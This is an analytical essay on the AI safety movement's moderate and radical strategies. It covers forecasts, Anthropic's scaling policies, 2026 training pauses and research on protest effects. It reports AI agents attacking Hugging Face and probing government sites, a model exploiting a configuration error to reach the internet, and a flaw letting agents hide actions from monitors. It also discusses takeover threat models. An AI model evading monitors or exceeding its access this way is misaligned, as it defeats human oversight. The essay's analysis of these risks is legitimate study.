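Both reports came from Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, finished the first in 2020. Her method, known as "bio anchors", uses the human brain as a guide to how large an AI model would have to be to match a person. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a model, and then when somebody could afford it, given that chips get cheaper and software gets more efficient. Her median date was 2050, meaning she thought human-level AI was as likely to arrive after that year as before it. But she spread her probabilities widely, and gave it about a 25% chance of arriving by 2040.

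Carlsmith's report, which he made public in 2021, estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He had in mind systems with three abilities. They would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They would make and carry out plans, and they would understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would let them do. He split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps held:

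| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

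The overall estimate is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Yudkowsky complained that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. A researcher pointed out that the 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build systems with three particular abilities, and that an AI agent needn't have all three. The researcher's own figure was 90% or 95%, and no higher because some other design might work better by the time anyone could build such systems. Yudkowsky had also dated Cotra's report a year too late.

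The 80% makes little difference, since raising it to 100% would lift the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. Yudkowsky has a better objection, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an outcome into many steps tend to put each probability a little too low, and the errors multiply. If Carlsmith had gone 15 percentage points higher on each of the first five steps and been certain of the sixth, his total would have been about 18%. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to disaster. The researcher who corrected Yudkowsky agreed that the report had this flaw and said he had thought so at the time. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

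It is harder to show that a wish to sound moderate caused any of this. Yudkowsky says moderates get ahead by believing nice-sounding things, but a cautious person with no interest in sounding reasonable could have given the same six numbers. Private estimates from the same years would help show the cause if they were much gloomier than the published ones.

Shlegeris replied that people weren't yet pressing companies for changes in 2020, which is a fair point. Cotra and Carlsmith worked for a funder and didn't spend their days defending safety measures to company engineers, so their errors aren't evidence of whether that kind of work makes people careful. But it also means that moderates, in Shlegeris's sense, have a track record of only a few years. Another commenter thought the two reports were still relevant, since "moderate" is a category, and a badly drawn category can mislead. For example,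 a category for people with crazy-sounding beliefs would group truth-seeking nonconformists with people who really are crazy.

### Whether the error was obvious

Yudkowsky's main defender said these weren't ordinary wrong forecasts. An error that looks obvious on reflection is a reason to suspect someone's whole way of thinking.

An opponent answered that it hadn't been obvious to him. He had thought about many of these questions before 2020 and mostly hadn't reached firm conclusions. He thought people should show that something is obvious before the answer is known. Afterwards, in his view, others should give credit for a correct prediction but ignore the claim that everyone ought to have seen it.

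A third commenter took the reasonable middle position that someone who calls a claim obviously false in advance deserves more credit if it turns out to be false than someone who only called it unlikely, and should lose more if it turns out to be true. Yudkowsky publicly attacked bio anchors in 2021, arguing that the comparison between AI models and brains was worthless, so he has a case for the extra credit. But he gave no exact year, only a median well before 2050.

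One exasperated reader took this to mean about 2040. On that reading, Yudkowsky gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and Cotra gave it 25%, a gap the reader considered close to nothing in this field. Neither outcome would justify calling the losing forecast crazy. Human-level AI arriving by 2040 would favour Yudkowsky's forecast by two to one, while its failure to arrive by then would favour Cotra's by three to two, since she gave that outcome 75% and he gave it 50%.

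We also don't know yet whose forecast is right. Forecasts published in 2026 still range from the late 2020s to about 2050, partly because forecasters define human-level AI differently. Cotra's median is now at the late end of that range, and her 25% chance by 2040 looks too low to many people. But they are comparing it with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

Readers also disagreed about how much harm the report did. In Yudkowsky's telling, effective altruists concluded that they had about 30 more years. One effective altruist replied that he found the report interesting but never put much weight on it, and that most people he knew read it the same way. Someone else thought he was underestimating its influence around Open Philanthropy. A report with wide error bars can still mislead if people remember only the date in the middle, though that would be largely the readers' fault.

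### What radicals predicted

One of Yudkowsky's own predictions now looks wrong. According to one commenter, he expected AI to take only days, weeks or months to go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. He had argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an AI that reached the first would pass the second almost immediately. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky had underestimated how much human abilities vary, and that AI had not advanced that fast in any field.

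Companies have spent several years selling models that are useful for intellectual work but can't overpower anyone. This counts against the prediction as the commenter described it, but it doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff from here. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before makes such a takeoff somewhat easier to imagine. The slower start also gave moderates like Shlegeris real models to test their safety measures on, which they wouldn't have had if AI had jumped straight to superintelligence.

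The radicals' most important prediction is that superintelligence would kill everyone, and nobody can check it in advance. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that dates are very hard to forecast and that their argument doesn't depend on one. That position is defensible, but it means their record consists mostly of side predictions, which could all be wrong even if the main one is right.

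### Responsible scaling policies in 2023

Moderates have a clearer record on policy, because they designed one that companies adopted. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, advised several organisations on responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices* describes how a company would state what level of AI capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or enlarging its models until those protections improved.

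Anthropic published the first such policy that September. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help make biological weapons, would need the safeguards of the next level. The company described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and beyond largely blank, hoping to fill them in later.

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger, who had helped to draft Anthropic's policy, defended it against pause campaigners. He liked their goal but thought "pause" was too vague to act on. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, so they should campaign to get that condition written into RSPs. He also thought companies would find it easier to promise restrictions on future models than on current ones.

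Hubinger then described how this could go well. Companies would promise to stop at certain capability thresholds, and governments would turn those promises into binding law, while researchers would learn to look inside a model and tell whether it was deceiving them. Once models became capable of taking over, a company would have to pass such a test before going further. He warned that he didn't expect all this to happen by default.

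Less than two weeks later, simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, compared RSPs with the rules in industries like nuclear power, where a company first states how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its risk is below that level. Anthropic's policy described it as "unlikely" that a level-3 model could escape and copy itself, without specifying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. When simeon_c asked some forecasters and safety researchers, several put the yearly chance of a level-3 system causing extinction at over 1%, and as high as 5%.

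Anthropic has had level-3 safeguards in place since May 2025, and humanity has survived. That is very weak evidence against even the highest of those estimates, because with a 5% risk each year, humanity would still have a 93% chance of surviving 18 months.

The critic, simeon_c, complained most sharply about what he called the "white knight clause". ARC Evals had suggested that a company might keep going past its own limits if less careful rivals were racing ahead, provided it said so openly. He argued that such a clause "kills commitments" because every company thinks it is one of the good ones. He also said that companies wouldn't adopt ambitious policies unless governments forced them to.

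Hubinger found this frustrating. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, and thought the real disagreement was about whether they would help or hinder regulation. The critic had devoted one short paragraph to that question. Christiano took a similar view in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He expected RSPs to make a pause more likely if companies couldn't get protections ready in time, but he didn't consider them a substitute for regulation.

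### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer promises to pause if the company can't keep risks acceptably low. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections but gave up promises about future ones. For instance, it now recommends protection against theft by hostile states to the whole industry instead of promising it. In return, it agreed to publish a list of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. According to Exame (2026), Anthropic will still consider a delay if it is in the lead and thinks that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

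Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had expected capability thresholds to be clear moments that would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety. Third, some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone.

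Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said another reason for it was the pressure the old policy put on Anthropic's own judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, the policy would have forced the company into a very costly slowdown. He had felt enormous pressure to find that models were still below the threshold, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. Critics of moderates worry about this kind of distortion, and here a safety policy was causing it. That is also a good reason to separate the people who measure a model's abilities from those who decide what to do about them, which Anthropic could have done without dropping the pledge.

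Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first, then warmed to it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the new reports. An Anthropic executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gave almost exactly the reasoning simeon_c had objected to, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

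### Whose prediction held

| Hope or prediction in 2023 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hubinger: other companies could be persuaded to adopt RSPs | Eleven others had adopted similar policies |
| Hubinger: governments would turn RSPs into binding limits | California, New York and the EU required published safety frameworks, but no pauses at set thresholds |
| Hubinger: companies would stop until they understood their models | Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop |
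| simeon_c: companies wouldn't adopt ambitious policies on their own | Anthropic had kept the achievable parts and dropped the most ambitious |
| simeon_c: an escape clause would kill the commitment | Anthropic had removed the commitment without using the clause |

On the whole, the critic's predictions were more accurate, but RSPs achieved more than he suggested. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and the laws that now require safety frameworks drew on the companies' own frameworks. A reviewer of Hubinger's post wrote in early 2025 that voluntary RSPs weren't "pauses done right", but that RSPs enforced through international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that government enforcement had been part of his plan from the start, which is true, but that part of the plan failed.

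He counted it as a strength that companies found it easy to make promises about models that didn't exist yet. This turned out to be a weakness, because Anthropic withdrew its promise as those models came closer. Anthropic had never defined level 4, so outsiders couldn't say exactly what it had given up.

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs and that critics read too much into them. But one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. The escape clause was public throughout. The first version allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, and the second also allowed them if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Moderates could have predicted the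 outcome from the footnotes, though any who relied on conversations with staff might easily have been misled.

Anthropic published a policy, as METR had asked, and this looked like success for more than two years. The example complicates Shlegeris's view that moderates benefit from seeing whether companies do what they ask.

The episode wasn't simply a win for radicals, because in that essay the critic was asking companies to follow ordinary risk management, not to pause. He also knew the subject well. He had spent months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, worked on AI standards alongside experts from fields like medical devices, and discussed RSPs with people involved in them. Many of the knowledgeable people he talked to came from outside the AI industry and had no reason to accept its assumptions.

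### The letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025

Campaigners have asked for much more than moderates have, and it's harder to say what they got. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark helps to lead, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company stopped and no government made them. Later that year, Hubinger claimed that nobody actually liked the six-month proposal or was still advocating for it.

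The letter failed to achieve what it asked for, but it may have done quite well at drawing attention. Within about eight months, leading scientists and the heads of AI companies had signed the statement on extinction, the US president had issued an executive order on AI, and Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety. Karnofsky remembers this period as roughly the peak of hopes for strict regulation. But GPT-4 came out in the same month as the letter and would have alarmed and impressed many people without it, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

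The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for something larger and less specific, a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. No ban has followed. Four months after the statement, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the leading company most associated with safety had moved further from what the signatories wanted. It would be unreasonable to blame the statement for this, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since early 2025. Supporters should be equally careful about claiming credit for AI companies' calls to slow down a year later.

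### The pauses of 2026

AI companies eventually stopped some of their training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that OpenAI did so twice in three months. The first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face and lasted two weeks. It applied to the reinforcement learning meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release.

The second pause began in September. KQED's headline linked it to agents that had probed government websites, while OpenAI later blamed a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause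 began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

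| | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's access to the internet |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of alignment and security |

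Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that was three months ahead would give up nearly half of its lead. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. But outsiders can't check when Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start. Anthropic also announced the delay less than two weeks after the MisAnthropic Statement attacked its reputation for safety and its shares began trading, when good news about safety was particularly welcome.

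### Who can claim credit

OpenAI's pauses came very soon after its agents misbehaved. No protest, open letter or evaluator's report had produced anything similar in the previous three years. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists hacking incidents that came to light between July and September, involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. It says the incidents brought wider support for critics who had long urged caution. Anthropic's leaders had seen all of these incidents when they decided to delay training, though the decision wasn't a response to any one of them.

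Both sides had warned that models might escape their developers' control, so the incidents support a belief they share but don't show whether improving monitoring or campaigning for a ban is the better response.

Moderates can say that the pauses resembled their proposals much more than the campaigners'. Each company stopped on its own, worked on particular safeguards, and restarted or planned to restart once those had improved. Amodei's explanation even has the form of an RSP, since he said the next generation of models required a higher standard than Anthropic then met. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that his November essay asks for laws that would block the training of models above certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. That is close to what Hubinger had hoped for in 2023. But Anthropic delayed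 its model nine months after dropping the promise that might have required a delay, so the written commitment can hardly have been the reason.

Moderates also helped with the repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers hadn't verified this. AI companies have also adopted some of Redwood's research, though they might have developed much of it anyway.

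Radicals can answer that they had been asking companies to stop for years while many moderates considered that unrealistic. Karnofsky wrote in February that if Anthropic paused alone to raise the alarm, it would look deluded and over-alarmist and would encourage its rivals. He allowed that circumstances might change, and they had by November, when Anthropic announced its delay and OpenAI, according to Lotz, echoed its call for guardrails. OpenAI's response is only an early reaction, and a six-week delay is much smaller than the pause Karnofsky had in mind, but the response suggests moderates may have been too pessimistic about what a company could achieve by acting alone.

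The campaigners still didn't get what they asked for. In the 2023 letter, they asked every company to stop for at least six months. Anthropic's delay is about a quarter as long and binds no other company. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who had campaigned for a global pause could reasonably see the delay as a welcome precedent, a substitute meant to make a real pause seem unnecessary, or both.

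In January, outsiders can judge how much the delay meant by whether Anthropic explains what standard it had set and how its next model meets it. If pretraining begins on schedule without that explanation, they will have no way to tell whether Anthropic paused for safety or only changed its timetable.

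## Whether the two strategies help or hinder each other

PauseAI's protests may make people more willing to listen to Redwood Research, even if no company does what PauseAI asks. They may also make every warning about AI, including Redwood's, sound slightly eccentric. Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect, which is any effect a movement's radical wing has on support for its moderate wing. The effect is positive if radicals make moderates look reasonable or frighten the authorities into settling with the moderates, and negative if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do.

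### Who paid for the civil rights movement

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied it in 1984 by examining what seven Black civil rights organisations received from outside donors such as churches, unions and foundations between 1952 and 1970. The National Urban League was the most moderate of them and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee the most radical. The moderates' income rose, whereas a white backlash against militancy should have reduced it. Haines concluded that the radicals had caused the increase, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides.

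Haines later expanded the argument into a book. In a review of the book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan (1990) points out that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing, though the gaps were smaller for the moderate organisations, whose income matters most to the argument. Morgan also notes that Haines credited the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable but didn't include either group's income.

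Even complete figures would show only that the moderates' income grew while radicals were active. Donors may have given more because segregation was constantly in the news. Or radicals may have turned to drastic tactics because the moderates were getting all the attention, in which case the moderates' success came first.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

An experiment can rule out such explanations. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) report two online experiments in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants read about one activist group, then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers randomly assigned the first group radical or moderate demands and, separately, radical or moderate tactics. In the climate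 experiment, the radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

| Average rating of the second group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (1 to 7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: identification (1 to 7) | 4.09 | 4.44 |
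| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group slightly, by about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. The gain was similar for Republicans and Democrats. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical in comparison, and seem to have identified with it more as a result.

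Radical demands hardly helped the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, they raised identification with it a little but did not raise support for it, and in the climate experiment they made no significant difference to any measure of the moderate group. Yet they badly hurt the group that made them. Demanding an end to all human use of animals lowered support for that group from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop its tactics caused.

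This matters for AI because "radical" in the AI debate refers to demands rather than tactics. PauseAI marches, hands out leaflets and writes to MPs, roughly as the group with moderate tactics did in these experiments. If the results carried over, PauseAI would neither help nor hurt Redwood much, while an activist who smashed a data centre's windows might help Redwood slightly and would badly damage their own group. But the experiments were about animal rights and climate change, and most people have thought much less about AI takeover. When people who have never heard of the danger come across a large demand, they may well learn that somebody takes it seriously.

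Simpson and colleagues also admit that their design favoured a positive effect. People read about the two groups in quick succession, which invites comparison, whereas someone who saw a blockade and then a petition months later might remember both groups only as climate activists. The experiments had no condition in which people read only about the moderate group, so they can't show whether moderates would be better off alone.

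Other research is less favorable to radical tactics. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports that extreme protests lowered support for policies such as a carbon tax and did not benefit a moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, in which such tactics lowered support for the cause. But two studies covered in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, suggest that radical protests alienate people from the activists without reducing support for the wider movement. Across this research, radical tactics fairly consistently hurt the group that uses them, but their effects on moderates and on the cause vary.

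Political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt told the University of Copenhagen (2025) that people who saw activists block a road to protest against new Danish motorways became more likely to support the motorways. Disruptive protests also made people rank climate change as a more important issue. A similar protest for an AI pause could therefore make people more worried about AI but less supportive of a pause. That might help moderates, since worried people who dislike the radical remedy will probably want a different one.

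### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, found an associated increase in support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organisation. One of the researchers, James Ozden, told Grist the result was "like a good-cop, bad-cop approach".

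Ozden's research group, Social Change Lab, had earlier published a detailed account of the survey, in which the polling firm YouGov questioned the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

The protests probably explain only part of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. On the researchers' scales, average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the total rise of 0.06. Even that third may not be an effect of the protests, because people were not randomly assigned to hear about Just Stop Oil. The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time, and people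 who followed the news closely would have heard more about both.

Social Change Lab reasonably answers that if general interest in the climate were responsible, people who learned more about Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies, and they didn't. But that finding should disappoint radicals, who presumably care more about policies than about Friends of the Earth's popularity. There were also signs of polarisation, as greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with less support for climate policies among people who had never identified with Friends of the Earth.

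### When the target is a handful of companies

The surveys and experiments above measured public opinion, but a campaign against AI companies can work without changing it, because a few executives decide what their companies do. It is enough for those executives to conclude that working with Redwood is less trouble than another year of protests, even if they like Redwood no more than PauseAI.

Baron (2012) distinguishes confrontational activists, who threaten to harm a company with a campaign unless it changes, from cooperative ones, who use their expertise to find changes that would benefit it. The two kinds can complement each other. When Rainforest Action Network threatened the retailer Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples turned to the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help.

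*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* combines a formal model of this situation with an online experiment. Participants playing companies offered more for the chance to work with the cooperative activist and avoid the campaign when the confrontational activist could do more harm. But the evidence is thin. Grandy and Hiatt observe that few studies have examined radical flank effects where companies are the targets, and people in an online game have much less at stake than Anthropic's board.

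In the same experiment, activists were gentler with a company that regulated itself, and that company offered them less than a company that cared only about profit did. AI campaigners have sometimes done the opposite, as when the MisAnthropic Statement singled out Anthropic, the company best known for safety. Its signatories think Anthropic's reputation is part of the harm, which is a coherent reason to single it out. But if making more promises brings a company more criticism, it may decide to make fewer.

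The good-cop, bad-cop approach also requires the company to believe that moderates and radicals are separate. An executive who suspects that a METR evaluator is passing tips to protesters will restrict the evaluator's access. This gives moderates a practical reason to keep their distance from campaigners, and doing so may also help them with the public. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained support when they actively distanced themselves from radicals. But a moderate who privately likes the radicals' work would have to be somewhat dishonest to do this, and the distancing would also make the two groups less willing to correct each other's mistakes.

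### The case for dividing the work

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris says he chose his work partly because of comparative advantage, the idea that people should do what they are best at relative to the alternatives, even if they are better than someone else at everything.

Suppose that in a year a researcher could either fix 12 weaknesses in companies' monitoring or hold 30 useful meetings with legislators, while a campaigner could fix 2 or hold 20. The researcher is better at both jobs. If each splits the year evenly, together they fix 7 weaknesses and hold 25 meetings. If the campaigner only holds meetings and the researcher spends a sixth of the year on them, they still hold 25 meetings but fix 10 weaknesses.

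The arithmetic favors dividing the work only if both kinds of work are worth doing. Shlegeris says that most of the remaining difference between him and radicals comes from real disagreement about the risks and about which measures would help. Someone who thinks all of Shlegeris's measures are useless shouldn't spend time promoting them, even if they would be good at it. The case for dividing the work is therefore strongest for people who are unsure which strategy will succeed. Employing both moderates and radicals also helps because, as described earlier, their opposite biases partly cancel out.

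It also assumes that neither job undermines the other. If fixing weaknesses makes legislators think the problem is under control, or if the meetings make companies stop sharing data, two specialists could achieve less than two people doing the same job.

### Lending companies credibility

Some radicals believe that moderates undo their work. When METR or Redwood advises an AI company, the company can point out that serious people are checking its models. Legislators may then see less need for a law, even though the company can end this voluntary arrangement whenever it likes.

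The first step is clearly true, because Amodei mentioned both organisations in his September essay. The second is harder to establish. Huang and Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Senator John Cornyn and David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, both answered the essay by saying that the companies were free to slow down on their own. So politicians do use the possibility of voluntary restraint as an argument against regulation. But neither man mentioned evaluators in his quoted remarks, and both might have opposed a law anyway.

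There is also evidence against the objection. Moderates helped design the safety frameworks that later laws drew on, and METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports give legislators facts they couldn't get from a protest. A moderate can reduce the danger by saying in every report that the review is no substitute for a legal requirement.

Moderates can also lose credibility by seeming too close to AI companies. According to Huang and Isaac, critics asked whether METR and Redwood have too many ties to Anthropic. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist and vocal critic of the leading AI companies, said of any future regulation that "it can't be anyone they know, and they can't write the rules". Gurley doesn't speak for the safety movement, but any law on dangerous models will need competent inspectors, and it will be harder to pass if the public considers the most competent ones compromised. Moderates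 may therefore need to distance themselves from the companies more than from the radicals.

### Looking safe instead of being safe

Public pressure can also lead a company to do whatever reassures protesters, which may not be what reduces the risk. The most useful safety research is often technical and hard to explain, so a company under pressure might move money from it to compliance staff, public relations and safety projects that look good to the public.

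Governments can make the same mistake. Suppose campaigners persuaded the public that a common training method was dangerous, and a government heavily restricted it. Companies might respond by having AI systems improve one another with less human involvement, which could easily be worse. Environmental campaigns have won bans on plastic straws, which probably did little for the climate.

A specific demand makes this less likely. A company can answer "Make AI safe" with a press release, but PauseAI UK's complaint about Google DeepMind concerned testing commitments the company had already made, so anyone could compare what it promised with what it did. Moderates know better than most people which measures matter and which are for show, and they could help by telling campaigners. They can do this publicly without revealing anything confidential about a particular company.

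### A pause that starts when a model fails a test

Moderates and radicals could both support a conditional pause, which would let companies keep training models until tests showed that one had become too dangerous. For example, a law might require a company to stop once its model could complete, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on other computers. The company could restart only after showing that it had dealt with the danger.

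This is less of a compromise than it sounds, because PauseAI Global also wants its pause to end once a condition is met, in its case binding international safety standards. The two proposals differ mostly in how the pause begins.

Starting the pause later has several advantages. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study during it. The failed test would be evidence of danger, which might persuade governments to extend the pause. The law would also be easier to pass, because many people who would never agree to stop today accept that nobody should build a model that is very likely to be dangerous.

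Supporters of an immediate pause can reply that a test might come too late. If a company tests a model only after training it, a dangerous model would already exist and somebody could steal it. Governments also often take years to negotiate a treaty, so the arrangements for stopping need to be ready well before any model fails. Finally, a campaign needs a short demand, and "Pause AI" is far easier to fit on a placard than a list of test thresholds.

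The most serious objection is that companies largely control the tests and what the public hears about them. Even an honest company has a strong incentive to interpret the results as a pass, as Karnofsky found at Anthropic.

Merely repeating a test can defeat it. Imagine that a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the company can test the model five times, with independent results, and report only the best one, the chance that the model passes at least once is

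1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

A test that seemed fairly strict would then miss two dangerous models out of three. The company wouldn't have to lie, since there is usually a plausible reason to think the earlier attempts were flawed. A law could prevent this by having outsiders run the tests, setting the number of attempts beforehand, and requiring publication of every result. The outsiders would also need much better contract terms than most embedded evaluators have now.

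Test results can also be unclear, as they were in Anthropic's biology tests. After such a result, training continues if the law stops only models that are proven dangerous, but stops if the law allows only models that are shown to be safe. Moderates and radicals could agree on every threshold and still disagree about which of these rules to adopt, so they should settle that first.

### Safeguards for both sides

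Shlegeris asked how campaigners could reduce the risks of activism to their judgement, and moderates could usefully ask the same question about their own work. Each of these safeguards would catch a different error:

| Safeguard | Error it would catch | What it would miss | Who has tried something like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates publish their funding | Verdicts that favour a donor or company | Friendships and hopes of a job | METR discloses its free access to models; Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding late |
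| Moderates write down red lines in advance | Standards that slip as a company behaves worse | Misconduct nobody foresaw | Anthropic, for its own models, until it dropped its promise to pause |
| Moderates argue regularly with critics | Assumptions they share with company staff | Mistakes the critics share | Shlegeris, in the comments under his essay |
| Radicals ask experts to review their claims | Factual errors and exaggeration | A badly chosen demand | Yudkowsky, whose readers corrected him after he had posted |
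| Radicals state opponents' views to the opponents' satisfaction | Caricatures of AI companies and moderates | Unfair weighing of views they understand | One of Shlegeris's readers described doing this as a hypothetical |

Most of these attempts were informal or happened too late, so they provide little evidence of how well the safeguards would work if an organisation used them routinely.

Red lines are useful only if they are specific. An adviser might write, for example, that they will stop working with a company if it releases a model that its own policy forbids, or if it twice refuses to let them publish a finding. Anthropic's experience shows that people tend to reconsider such promises just as they become hard to keep. The adviser should therefore give their list of red lines to someone outside the organisation, preferably a critic, who will question any changes. The adviser may still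 have good reasons to change the list, but will have to explain them.

Arguing with critics works best on a regular schedule. A moderate who waits until they feel doubtful may wait a long time, because comfortable assumptions don't cause doubt. Every three months, for instance, Redwood could invite a well-informed PauseAI member to attack its plans. The critic shouldn't always be the same person, since they might become a friend and grow less critical.

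Radicals have trouble finding experts to review their leaflets because many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies the leaflets attack. Academics and former employees would be better reviewers, and they should see each leaflet before it is printed. Campaigners needn't accept every comment, but they could keep a public list of corrections, as newspapers do.

Campaigners could use a blind test to check whether they understand their opponents. Five supporters of Anthropic's strategy and five campaigners would each write a page defending it. Other supporters would then read all ten pages without names and guess which writers believed what they wrote. If they judged the campaigners' pages sincere about as often as the supporters' pages, the campaigners would understand the strategy well enough to criticise it. Moderates should take the same test with the case for a pause,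 and some might do worse than they expect.
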